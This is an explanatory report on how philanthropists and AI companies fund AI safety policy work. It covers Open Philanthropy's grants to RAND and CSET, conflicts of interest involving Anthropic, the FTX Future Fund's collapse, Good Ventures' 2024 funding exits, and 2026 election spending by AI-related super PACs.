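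Politico's second report, in December, said that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for the order's fourth section. Senator Cruz later raised this in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), and added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's September testimony. The letter is partisan. In it, Cruz also accuses RAND of helping the government censor conservatives, wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, and describes the 2023 gifts as money for AI, although by Politico's figures almost two-thirds was for biosecurity. His claim about the testimony is more useful, because anyone can check it by comparing two public documents.

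RAND acknowledged that it had contributed to Biden's executive order. According to Cruz, RAND spokesman Hiday described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that Hiday also said RAND's work is to research important subjects and share the results. One AI researcher told Politico, as quoted by Liberty Nation, that a think tank gives "technical assistance" when it helps officials carry out their own priorities, but that RAND had become an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions itself.

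That distinction is reasonable, but think tanks exist largely to propose policies. RAND's case would be unusual if the donor's money had changed its proposals, and neither Politico nor Cruz produced evidence that it had. Matheny and Alstott both came to RAND from the White House, and Matheny had shared Open Philanthropy's outlook since at least 2019. The money probably bought staff and time for people who already held these opinions, as it had at CSET. Officials also adopted only part of what RAND's people wanted, since the order required companies to report on their models but not to obtain a licence. RAND researchers warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

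### Whether distant risks crowded out present ones

Politico took many of the placements in its first report from Horizon's website, and Open Philanthropy published its largest grants with its reasons. So when Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that the report exposed an organisation "covertly" wielding influence, the word was too strong for much of what Politico described. But Alstott's licensing plan was private, and few people who met a Horizon fellow in a Senate office would have thought to look up who funded the fellowship.

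Politico documented the money, the placements and the personal ties well. Its larger claims are that the network drew Congress's attention away from AI's present harms and that this helped the leading AI companies. Both claims rest on the judgement of the experts it interviewed.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that the network's concerns were "almost like a caricature" of reality. She feared that Congress would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian said that Congress tends to act on a technology once and then stop paying attention, so it might not consider both sets of problems. Hiday's reply, that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time, is true but may not apply to Congress.

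If attention is as scarce as Venkatasubramanian says, a bill on privacy or bias would probably have lost its place to one on catastrophes, but Politico did not identify such a bill. Berger wrote that the Senate's 2023 forums, which the fellows attended, led to no meaningful AI legislation in 2024. So the people worried about extinction did not use Congress's one chance to legislate on a law of their own. Their argument may still have delayed other bills, but that would be very hard to detect.

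Raji argued that licensing would entrench a few large companies, because only they could afford to meet the conditions for a licence. Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies but would not affect start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Many of the experts Politico consulted disagreed with him.

Both arguments can hold at different stages of a company's growth. Suppose only models that cost more than $100 million to train need a licence. A start-up with a $5 million model pays nothing and gains a small advantage, as Levine says. If it later wants to compete with OpenAI, it has to pay for a licence that OpenAI already has. How much this protects OpenAI depends on how much compliance costs relative to the $100 million for training. A $1 million licence would hardly matter, but a two-year wait for approval could be decisive.

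The companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to create licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed them because they looked like "picking winners". Matheny, the best-known member of Open Philanthropy's network in Washington, favoured licensing, and that September he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. He would hardly have backed a policy that one of Anthropic's founders had publicly rejected if the network had been lobbying for the company.

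### Paying for advocacy

By the end of 2024, advice alone was achieving less. Berger complained of a "well-organized, and vocal" lobby against safety regulation. The governor of California had vetoed SB 1047, the safety bill that FLI also supported. Berger had not expected so much opposition, and he wondered whether safety advocates had made avoidable mistakes. He thought the first version of the bill had provoked opposition from some thoughtful and influential people, and that the hostility of open-source developers had done damage.

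Open Philanthropy began to support more groups that openly advocate policies. According to its grants database, it gave $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, whose work includes policy research and "AI-related issue promotion." The database also lists two grants to Global Shield, totaling $2.32 million over two years, to advocate policies against global catastrophes. Good Ancestors, an Australian group, received $580,236 for similar work there. In early 2025 the foundation was also about to hire its own director of government relations.

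These three groups received a total of $5.9 million, about 6% of what CSET got. The foundation was also ending its support for the Center for AI Safety, which combines research with advocacy and organised a 2023 public letter about the risk of extinction from AI. It gave the center an "exit grant" of $1.87 million to cover about one more year.

Forbes India reports that the couple's AI grants now extend to "policy advocacy and even lobbying". The advocacy is easier to see in the grants above than the lobbying, partly because a charity that receives general support decides whether to use it for lobbying. Under the tax formula, a charity that spent $1.5 million a year, the yearly value of the grant to the Center for Responsible Innovation, could spend up to $225,000 of that on lobbying.

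Advocacy also challenges the reasoning behind the earlier grants. In 2020 Muehlhauser already counted some advocacy among the things he funded, but he had no settled list of policy goals. A campaign group has to choose goals. When Open Philanthropy gives it general support, the group chooses them itself, as CSET did, but its mistakes can do more harm. A poor think tank report is usually forgotten, whereas a poorly drafted bill can unite opponents who then fight the next bill. Berger feared that roughly this had happened in California.

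### Ties to Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Two years later he promised Politico that any returns would go entirely to his philanthropic work. He said he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to make powerful AI safer as it came to market. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India they wanted to put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

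The transfer bound Moskovitz more than the promise did, because he could have changed his mind about shares he still owned but cannot take money back from a non-profit. The non-profit still gains when Anthropic's value rises. If the company doubled in value, the couple would have another $500 million to give away, about half of what Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025. Someone who cares about malaria or AI safety may want that money as much as an investor would. Selling the shares would end that incentive but give up any later growth. It would not change Moskovitz's belief that Anthropic is good for safety, which could affect his view of regulation more than the money does.

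Personal ties are harder to move into a separate vehicle. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its director of AI strategy in 2023, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. People with such ties usually recuse themselves from decisions that affect the other party. Recusal works well for a grant to Anthropic itself but badly for policy grants, which pay think tanks to advise on rules for the whole industry, because almost all of them could help or hurt Anthropic. Karnofsky would have had to leave most AI policy to somebody else to avoid the conflict completely. In March 2025 Berger put Emily Oehlsen, the foundation's new president, in charge of its AI work.

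In 2023 Muehlhauser was running the governance grants and also sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. This rules out profit as a motive, but directors owe a duty to their company even if they own no shares. RAND similarly said that it had reviewed Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust for conflicts, and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". Neither answer addresses loyalty to a company whose success both men may have thought important for the world.

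OpenAI had fewer such links with the foundation's staff, but some with its donor, Dustin Moskovitz. Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company Asana in 2016, a year before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and OpenAI and Asana shared a board member in 2023. The grant gave Open Philanthropy no shares in OpenAI, and according to Forbes India, neither the couple nor their foundation owns any part of the company.

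Levine called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. He is probably right about the main motive. Open Philanthropy wrote about the dangers of AI in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and rules strict enough to prevent a catastrophe could cost Anthropic a great deal. But officials who read a think tank's advice cannot see anyone's motives, so they need to know about the shares, the board seats and the marriage.

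### A new name and more donors

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The "Co" refers to its work with several donors and "efficient" to its emphasis on efficiency. Tuna told Stanford PACS that it had become "an explicitly multidonor organization". Berger had already written that it was increasingly wrong to see it as a single funder making top-down decisions, because each outside donor had its own preferences.

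Donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supplied over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's total. According to Forbes India, that money helped start two funds, one for reducing lead poisoning and one for economic growth. AI policy groups therefore probably still depend almost entirely on Moskovitz and Tuna.

New money for AI work may come from donors who are less independent of the industry. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to handle a large share of the fortunes that a stock market listing would create. Berger told him that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has no personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. But if that money arrives, Coefficient Giving will be helping people who made their fortunes at an AI company choose which groups advise the government on regulating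 it.

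## Two sudden losses of funding: FTX in 2022 and Good Ventures in 2024

Moskovitz wanted other large donors to help fund work on AI risk long before Anthropic's staff were rich enough to do so. In early 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became one. Moskovitz later wrote that when FTX arrived "it felt like plurality was happening". Nine months after its arrival, FTX was bankrupt. In 2024 Moskovitz stopped funding some of the work he had supported, although he still had the money.

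### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation, whose money came mainly from Bankman-Fried, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. In its launch statement, *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the fund said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute $1 billion. It sought projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and its interests included the safe development of AI. Its small staff included Nick Beckstead, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, and William MacAskill, one of the Oxford philosophers who started effective altruism.

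The fund made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million in about four months. At that rate it would have given away about $400 million in a year, roughly what Open Philanthropy was then giving to all causes. It tried three ways of choosing recipients, and they had quite different results for AI. The amounts below are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.

| Who chose the recipients | Grants and investments | Total | Part for AI |
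|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |
| Staff, from an open call | 69 | $27 million | $5 million |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $20 million |

Regrantors were part-time outsiders with a budget to give away as they saw fit. The fund wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) that large funders often miss the best opportunities, and that people closer to the work might find them. The program began with 21 regrantors and soon had more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked the regrantors' choices mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm, usually within 72 hours. More than a third of the regrantors' money went to AI, compared with 7% of the money staff gave on their own initiative.

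The fund did not count AI policy grants separately. Its $20 million for AI included technical research, and it gave another $2 million for work on relations between great powers. Even if all $22 million had gone to policy work, that would have been a sixth of the fund's total and about as much as Open Philanthropy gave RAND ($21.5 million). The fund therefore mattered to policy groups more as a second place to apply for money than for the grants it had already given them.

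### Unpaid grants and demands for repayment

In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. Billions of dollars had gone to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Anyone who had left a job or hired staff because of a promised grant had to find the money elsewhere. *Future Fund*, an entry on the EA Forum, puts the fund's lifetime grants at around $100 million. The $132 million figure may be higher because it includes investments, or because some grants never reached their recipients.

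Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money. US bankruptcy law allows the estate, meaning the administrators who collect what the failed company owned and was owed, to recover money that an insolvent company gave away in the two years before it filed. The estate does not have to show that the recipient did anything wrong. A supplier who sold FTX computers at a fair price could keep the payment, because FTX had received something of equal value. A charity gives its donor nothing that creditors could sell, so an honest grantee might owe the whole grant even after spending it.

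The Center for AI Safety faced this risk. In October 2023 FTX's lawyers asked the bankruptcy court for power to demand records from the center. They said it had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022 and had declined to account for the money voluntarily. All the payments came within about six months of the collapse, well within the two years. The sum was about three and a half times Open Philanthropy's later exit grant to the center. The request for records was not yet a claim for repayment, but a careful board would have stopped treating the $6.5 million as money it could spend.

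In late 2023, Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022.

Groups that had never taken money from FTX also suffered, because its former grantees now applied to the remaining funders. Open Philanthropy had less to give than a year earlier, since a steep fall in Facebook's share price in 2022 had shrunk Moskovitz's fortune. It paused most new commitments for work on the long-term future, including AI risk, then resumed in January 2023 with a higher bar. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants for similar work, also raised its bar. Bergal (2023), writing for that fund, reported that applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in 2023, so some of the pressure came from growth in the field.

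Open Philanthropy grew despite its higher bar for grants. Berger (2024) wrote in March 2024 that it had nearly doubled its annual giving in two years, to more than $750 million across all causes. But its grantees had lost their main alternative funder, and Moskovitz had again become the one donor whom critics of the whole movement could hold responsible. Even while FTX existed, it had done little to protect him from that. He wrote that outsiders saw him as "just another 'adherent of SBF's [Bankman-Fried's] worldview'".

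### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would by default add no new causes in the near term. The exits amounted to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. If its total grants were close to the figure Berger had reported, the exits came to less than about $38 million a year. Good Ventures wrote that it had expanded too quickly and that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many subjects. It said that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

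Berger told effective altruists the news in *An update from Good Ventures*, a post on their forum, and apologised to the grantees for the surprise. He called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophes. He gave one example of a subject that Good Ventures would not take up: digital minds, or research into whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Neither organisation published a full list of these subjects, so grantees had to work out the rest by comparing notes.

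They identified the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, along with parts of the rationalist community, as areas Good Ventures would not support. The rationalists are a loose, mostly online movement devoted to clear reasoning, and they were among the first people to worry about AI. Good Ventures also would not support some right-of-centre AI policy work. Open Philanthropy stopped funding efforts to recruit high-school students to effective altruism as well, but that was its own policy and may have had other reasons.

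Grants that make up five per cent of a foundation's giving can still provide most of a grantee's income. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* (2024), another forum thread, the Shrimp Welfare Project reported that Open Philanthropy had supplied 80% to 90% of its money. The project's last grant from Open Philanthropy ran until the end of 2025, and by then the Navigation Fund, which spends the cryptocurrency fortune of Jed McCaleb, had promised to fill the gap through 2026. The Navigation Fund also took over funding for the insect work of the research group Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities had more trouble funding its work on digital minds, for which it had found some money but no long-term commitment.

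### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered critics at length under Berger's post. At first he agreed that Oliver Habryka, a grantee, was "basically right" that he and Tuna cared about their public reputation and about the harm that "weird" projects might do them. He added that he also worried about the whole movement's image, since research on digital minds, for example, might lead people to think that AI safety was about robots waking up as in the *Terminator* films. When readers concluded that the whole decision was about public relations, he withdrew the remark and complained that they were ignoring his other reasons.

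Attention was one of these. He wrote that every subject used some of his energy and that he resented the effort more when the work did not convince him. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time without deciding that it deserved money that could go to chickens or pigs, and he preferred to let a donor who believed in it take over. His political work in 2024 also made him anxious about retribution. He regarded energy, stress and political influence as "more finite than capital".

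Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did. In comments collected on his forum profile, he wrote that he did not want to find out that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. He had tried to handle such problems grant by grant, but could not predict from a proposal which grants would cause them, and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the decisions to its staff. So he excluded whole categories of grants, knowing that he would lose some good projects.

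One forum user suggested that Good Ventures could avoid the blame by endowing an independent body to make the controversial grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team had told him it was naive. As an example of how funders can be blamed for what their grantees do independently, he cited Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. Good Ventures made a grant to a group in 2019 for unrelated work, the group later supported Boudin, and many people in the city still held Moskovitz responsible for him.

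These reasons are a fairly persuasive account of how much one person can bear, but they are a less persuasive way to decide which work on AI is useful, and Moskovitz did not really claim otherwise. He wrote that he would rather "leave potential value on the table" than stay responsible for that community. He hoped that others would pay for the work, but most of the excluded subjects had no other donor of his size.

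### How grantees and staff had adjusted

Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains the rationalist web forum LessWrong and is separate from the Lightcone Foundation that holds FLI's reserve. He objected that Good Ventures had described its decision misleadingly. Lightcone Infrastructure could no longer get a grant, even though it works on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded. He thought Good Ventures was excluding particular methods, associations and conclusions, whatever subject a group worked on. Moskovitz replied that "broad strokes" had been necessary, and Habryka accepted that this described the policy more accurately.

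Habryka gave a fuller account in a 2025 podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He dates the change to between mid-2023 and early 2024, which would mean Open Philanthropy's staff were already adjusting months before the announcement. He says the staff had too little contact with Moskovitz to argue for exceptions, so they approved only projects so obviously safe for his reputation that nobody would need to ask him, and turned down others that he might have accepted if someone had explained them.

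The hosts warned listeners that the episode was one-sided. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own, and it sent a written response. One commenter, who admitted to knowing little of the background, thought Habryka had misjudged Moskovitz's motive. The commenter believed that Moskovitz considered some of the opinions rationalists tolerated to be racist, and that he would have refused to pay for them even if nobody were watching. Moskovitz's remarks about platforms fit that explanation at least as well as a fear of bad publicity. Under either explanation, a grantee who wants to stay funded has to avoid the same associations.

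The dispute over the political right is the most important part of this for policy work. In November 2024 Austin Chen, whose organisation Manifund distributes grants, reposted Habryka's claim that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". Habryka said that Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and wanted no association with conservative groups, and that this pushed a large part of AI policy to one side of American politics. The repost included Habryka's warning that he was speculating.

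A senior figure in effective altruism answered "This is false" and gave no evidence. Others offered counterexamples, including a 2021 grant to the American Conservative Union's centre for criminal justice and three grants for immigration policy to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots. These disprove the broadest version of the charge, but none of them was for AI policy, and the 2021 grant was made well before Moskovitz changed his mind.

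Muehlhauser, who ran the governance grants, confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He called the boundary fuzzy and said that Habryka's phrase "even slightly" greatly overstated the restriction. Good Ventures still paid for work that dealt with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships. For groups that it would not support, his team looked for money from the more than 20 other philanthropists it advised. He thought that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available, but after years of searching he still lacked good proposals.

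Habryka doubted this. He thought Open Philanthropy did not meet most of the people who could do such work. He also pointed out that the other donors turned down most of its recommendations, as Muehlhauser had acknowledged, and guessed that public criticism of Moskovitz or Good Ventures could ruin a group's chance of a grant. Muehlhauser said his team had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental questions, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe.

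Muehlhauser's evidence cannot settle the matter, because self-censorship would also cause a shortage of proposals. If ten people think of starting a conservative group on AI safety and eight give up because they expect a refusal, the foundation sees two proposals and concludes there are few good ones. The same shortage would appear if hardly any conservatives were interested, and Muehlhauser noted that most people in the field were personally left of centre. To tell these two explanations apart, one would need to know how many right-leaning applicants the foundation had rejected and why, or talk to people who never applied.

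Habryka had lost his own funding, so he is not a neutral witness, and he relied heavily on private conversations. But the donor's side has largely confirmed that some restriction existed. Muehlhauser confirmed it in 2024, and in October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would consider "a wider range" of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case, and would also support work on digital minds. Moskovitz, relying on Habryka's account of how people felt, accepted that his decisions had had "a chilling effect", and wrote that he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. The claim that Open Philanthropy rejected everything right of centre remains unproven, and Muehlhauser's account makes it unlikely.

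Whatever the exact boundary, the timing was bad for the right-leaning groups because they had the least access to Good Ventures' money in 2024, just before Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress. Muehlhauser called work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected" that year.

### Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for Jaan Tallinn and sometimes for other donors, was the main alternative for many groups that Good Ventures would not support. Habryka had helped develop it. He also worked on Lightspeed Grants, a related scheme that he hoped would attract more donors. He complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from both. Moskovitz wrote that he was sorry if that was so, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost.

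For each round, the fund appoints a panel of recommenders, who read the applications and estimate the value of the first dollar to each group, how quickly that value falls as the group receives more, and the point at which another dollar would be worth nothing. Software then uses these estimates to simulate the recommenders taking turns to give away small sums. At each turn, a recommender's money goes to the group where that person values the next dollar most, after counting what the others have already given. The recommenders look at the results, discuss their disagreements and revise their figures. Tallinn then decides how much weight to give each recommender and makes the final decision on the grants.

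Suppose three recommenders have $300,000 each. One values the first dollar to a controversial policy group at 9 points, falling steadily to zero at $900,000. The other two think the group is worthless. All three value the first dollar to a research group at 4 points, also falling steadily to zero at $900,000. The first recommender gives all $300,000 to the policy group, because even the last of those dollars is worth about 6 points, more than any dollar to the research group. The other two give their $600,000 to the research group. A majority vote would have given the policy group nothing.

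A group that most people dislike can thus get funding if it convinces one recommender, though Tallinn can undo this by giving that recommender little weight. Longterm Wiki's list of grants includes $189,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, in July 2023, and $300,000 to the Flourishing Future Foundation and $667,000 to Ovelle Bio in 2025. These are useful sums for a small organisation, but Open Philanthropy's two-year grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that year was 17 times as large as the Ovelle Bio grant.

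The recommenders have little time to check what applicants tell them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has served three times, struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support (Mowshowitz 2025, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*). He worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications, so he relied on rules of thumb. He gave low priority to training programmes because he expected other funders to favour them. This choice does less damage than it would if he were the sole funder, since the other recommenders can spend their shares differently.

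Tallinn is independent of Moskovitz, but both men invested in Anthropic in 2021. A group that wants strict rules for AI companies may therefore find that its two most likely funders have money tied to the same AI company. A fall in the value of AI companies could also reduce both men's donations.

### Protection against a bankrupt donor and against one who changes his mind

Reserves help in both situations, but less against a bankruptcy. Suppose a policy group spends $2 million a year, gets $1.2 million of it from one donor and has $1 million in the bank. If the donor changes his mind, the group can replace his money from its reserve for ten months while it looks for another donor. If he goes bankrupt and the estate demands last year's $1.2 million back, the reserve is $200,000 short. Building the reserve from the same donor's grants would not have helped, because the estate could claim that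 money too.

An endowment is the strongest protection against a donor changing their mind, as it was for FLI when Buterin objected to its campaigns. It protects much less if the donor turns out to have been insolvent when he gave the money.

Having several funders helps if their fortunes do not fall at the same time. In 2022 cryptocurrencies and technology shares both lost value, so Moskovitz was poorer just when FTX's grantees turned to Open Philanthropy. The Good Ventures withdrawal in 2024 was easier to absorb because Moskovitz's preferences did not affect McCaleb's and Tallinn's money. A second funder is most useful to a group before it loses the first, because staff who know they could get money elsewhere have less reason to guess what the first funder would dislike.

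Regranting spreads decisions among many people, but the money still comes from one donor. More than 100 regrantors chose grants for the Future Fund, and they all lost their budgets at once when FTX collapsed. Regranting could offer more protection against a change in the donor's preferences, if the donor really leaves the regrantors alone. Moskovitz's experience with Boudin suggests that many donors would interfere because the public blames them for grants they did not choose.

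Good Ventures, unlike FTX, was solvent and could give its grantees notice. It told those affected before it told the public, and at least some, such as the Shrimp Welfare Project, had more than a year of funding left, which gave them time that FTX's grantees did not have. One forum user compared Good Ventures' withdrawal to a mass layoff, for which American law requires a longer warning because so many people will be looking for the same jobs at once.

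New donors may also add less variety than expected if they take advice from the same people. Habryka thought that a new donor of more than about $200 million should hire staff away from Open Philanthropy and set up separately, because advisers who stayed there would keep Moskovitz's reputation in mind. Moskovitz disagreed, but offered to leave the board if that would help other donors feel independent. There are also few advisers to choose from. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that between 30 and 60 people worldwide do this grantmaking and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

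## Money from AI companies and their staff: the 2026 elections and Anthropic's listing

The largest donors of earlier years made their fortunes mostly outside AI, in social media, internet calls and cryptocurrency. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic and some of its staff became large donors too. The groups they supported advertised for and against candidates for Congress, which charities are barred from doing. Others in the AI industry had already started funding such advertising.

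### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC that began work in August 2025, supports candidates who want one light set of national AI rules in place of state laws. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms, and the Brockmans say they are giving personally. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group.

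Leading the Future's model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which put $133 million into congressional races in 2024. Fairshake spent heavily against a few critics, supported likely winners in both parties and said little about cryptocurrency in its advertisements. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* describes the same approach at Leading the Future, which shares a strategist with Fairshake. Leading the Future has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission, whose advertisements for a Texas candidate called him a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs.

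The group's early totals included pledges as well as money received. In late 2025 Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* put the group's funds at more than $100 million, half of it from Brockman. The network claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of that year, but its main committee had reported only $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). By June 2026 the Brockmans had given $25 million and donors tied to Andreessen Horowitz had given $100 million. Brockman later cancelled a second $25 million, about half of his reported $50 million.

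### Public First Action and the source of its election money

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in November 2025. The group supports stricter rules for AI and opposes federal attempts to override state laws. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function" for starting Public First Action.

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), so it can lobby freely and keep its donors' names private. It sends money to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which can support either party.

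Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the 501(c)(4) in February 2026. It argued that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to AI safeguards and that few organised efforts existed on the other side. The Star's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026), a Reuters report, discussed the gift in terms of the candidates the group supported, including Marsha Blackburn, a Republican running for governor of Tennessee. Many readers concluded that Anthropic was paying for election advertisements.

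In April, a spokesperson said Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, then said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that the 501(c)(4) had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs by the spring. Anthropic was the 501(c)(4)'s only publicly known donor, but the restriction kept its money out of the super PACs, so the $5.5 million must have come from donors who are not publicly known.

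Six people had by then given directly to the super PACs, which must name their donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the most, $500,000, and said that Leading the Future had motivated him. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was also among the six. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC, which was free to spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

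The $5.5 million is an early minimum. Jobs and Democracy alone later spent about $15 million on one race, and the unnamed donors' contribution probably grew too. Transformer found the anonymity ironic in a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, and noted that Leading the Future names all the donors to its super PACs. Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that keeps its donors private, but does not use it as its main vehicle for elections. Cohen thought the arrangement at Public First Action "seems pretty standard", and such arrangements are common in Washington.

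The condition on Anthropic's money also restricts less than it seems to. Suppose a group has $60 million and plans to spend $40 million on elections and $20 million on public education. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The group can use that money for education and put all of its own $60 million into elections, which raises its election budget by $20 million without breaking the condition.

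Public First Action could have used Anthropic's gifts to pay for most of its non-election work and spent nearly all its other money on elections, but nobody outside the group knows whether it did. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported on 30 June that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million, so at least $60 million had come from others. By its own count, Public First spent just over $63 million on the midterms.

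In September, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that half of Public First Action's $80 million had come from Anthropic. That share is probably too high, because the $80 million total predates the July gift. Including the gift, the total would be at least $100 million and Anthropic's share at most 40%.

### Tech workers' groups and gifts to campaigns

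The Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group supported by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and a related non-profit by October, according to International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026). Most of its known election spending went on attacking candidates, and it says it will oppose people the AI industry supports.

Staff at AI companies also donate directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000 in total. These donors gave an average of over $12,500 each, which implies there were about 70 of them. OpenAI employees had given just over $300,000, and many of their largest donors seemed to work on safety.

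These sums are small compared with a super PAC's budget, but each dollar helps the candidate more. A super PAC may not coordinate with the campaign it supports, so it has to guess what would help, and it spends part of its money on its own staff. A candidate can use a direct donation to hire organisers or answer an attack the same day. In April Anthropic also set up a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which donates to candidates in both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily and may give up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

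### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a 35-year-old member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in the middle of Manhattan. The district is heavily Democratic, so the primary would probably decide the election. A month later Leading the Future made him its first target.

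At first the super PAC's attack seemed to help Bores, who had been far from leading a crowded field. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, judged that the attack had failed. Bores could now tell Democratic voters that a very rich industry was afraid of him.

The first advertisement said that Bores's law would "crush innovation" and that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX, were backing him. Popular Information found the claim about Bankman-Fried inaccurate. The only link was that Bores had donors from effective altruism, which Bankman-Fried had once funded. FTX's collapse was thus still doing the movement some harm three years later, even in a race that involved no FTX money.

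Think Big then turned to a subject Democrats cared about more. It attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which has contracts with the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. He also pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was funding Leading the Future.

Bores had his own supporters in the industry. Anthropic employees had given his campaign $168,500 by February 2026. An Anthropic researcher was the only donor in 2025 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores. A watchdog group raised the possibility of illegal coordination because the super PAC was so close to his campaign. Most of this support came later, from Jobs and Democracy.

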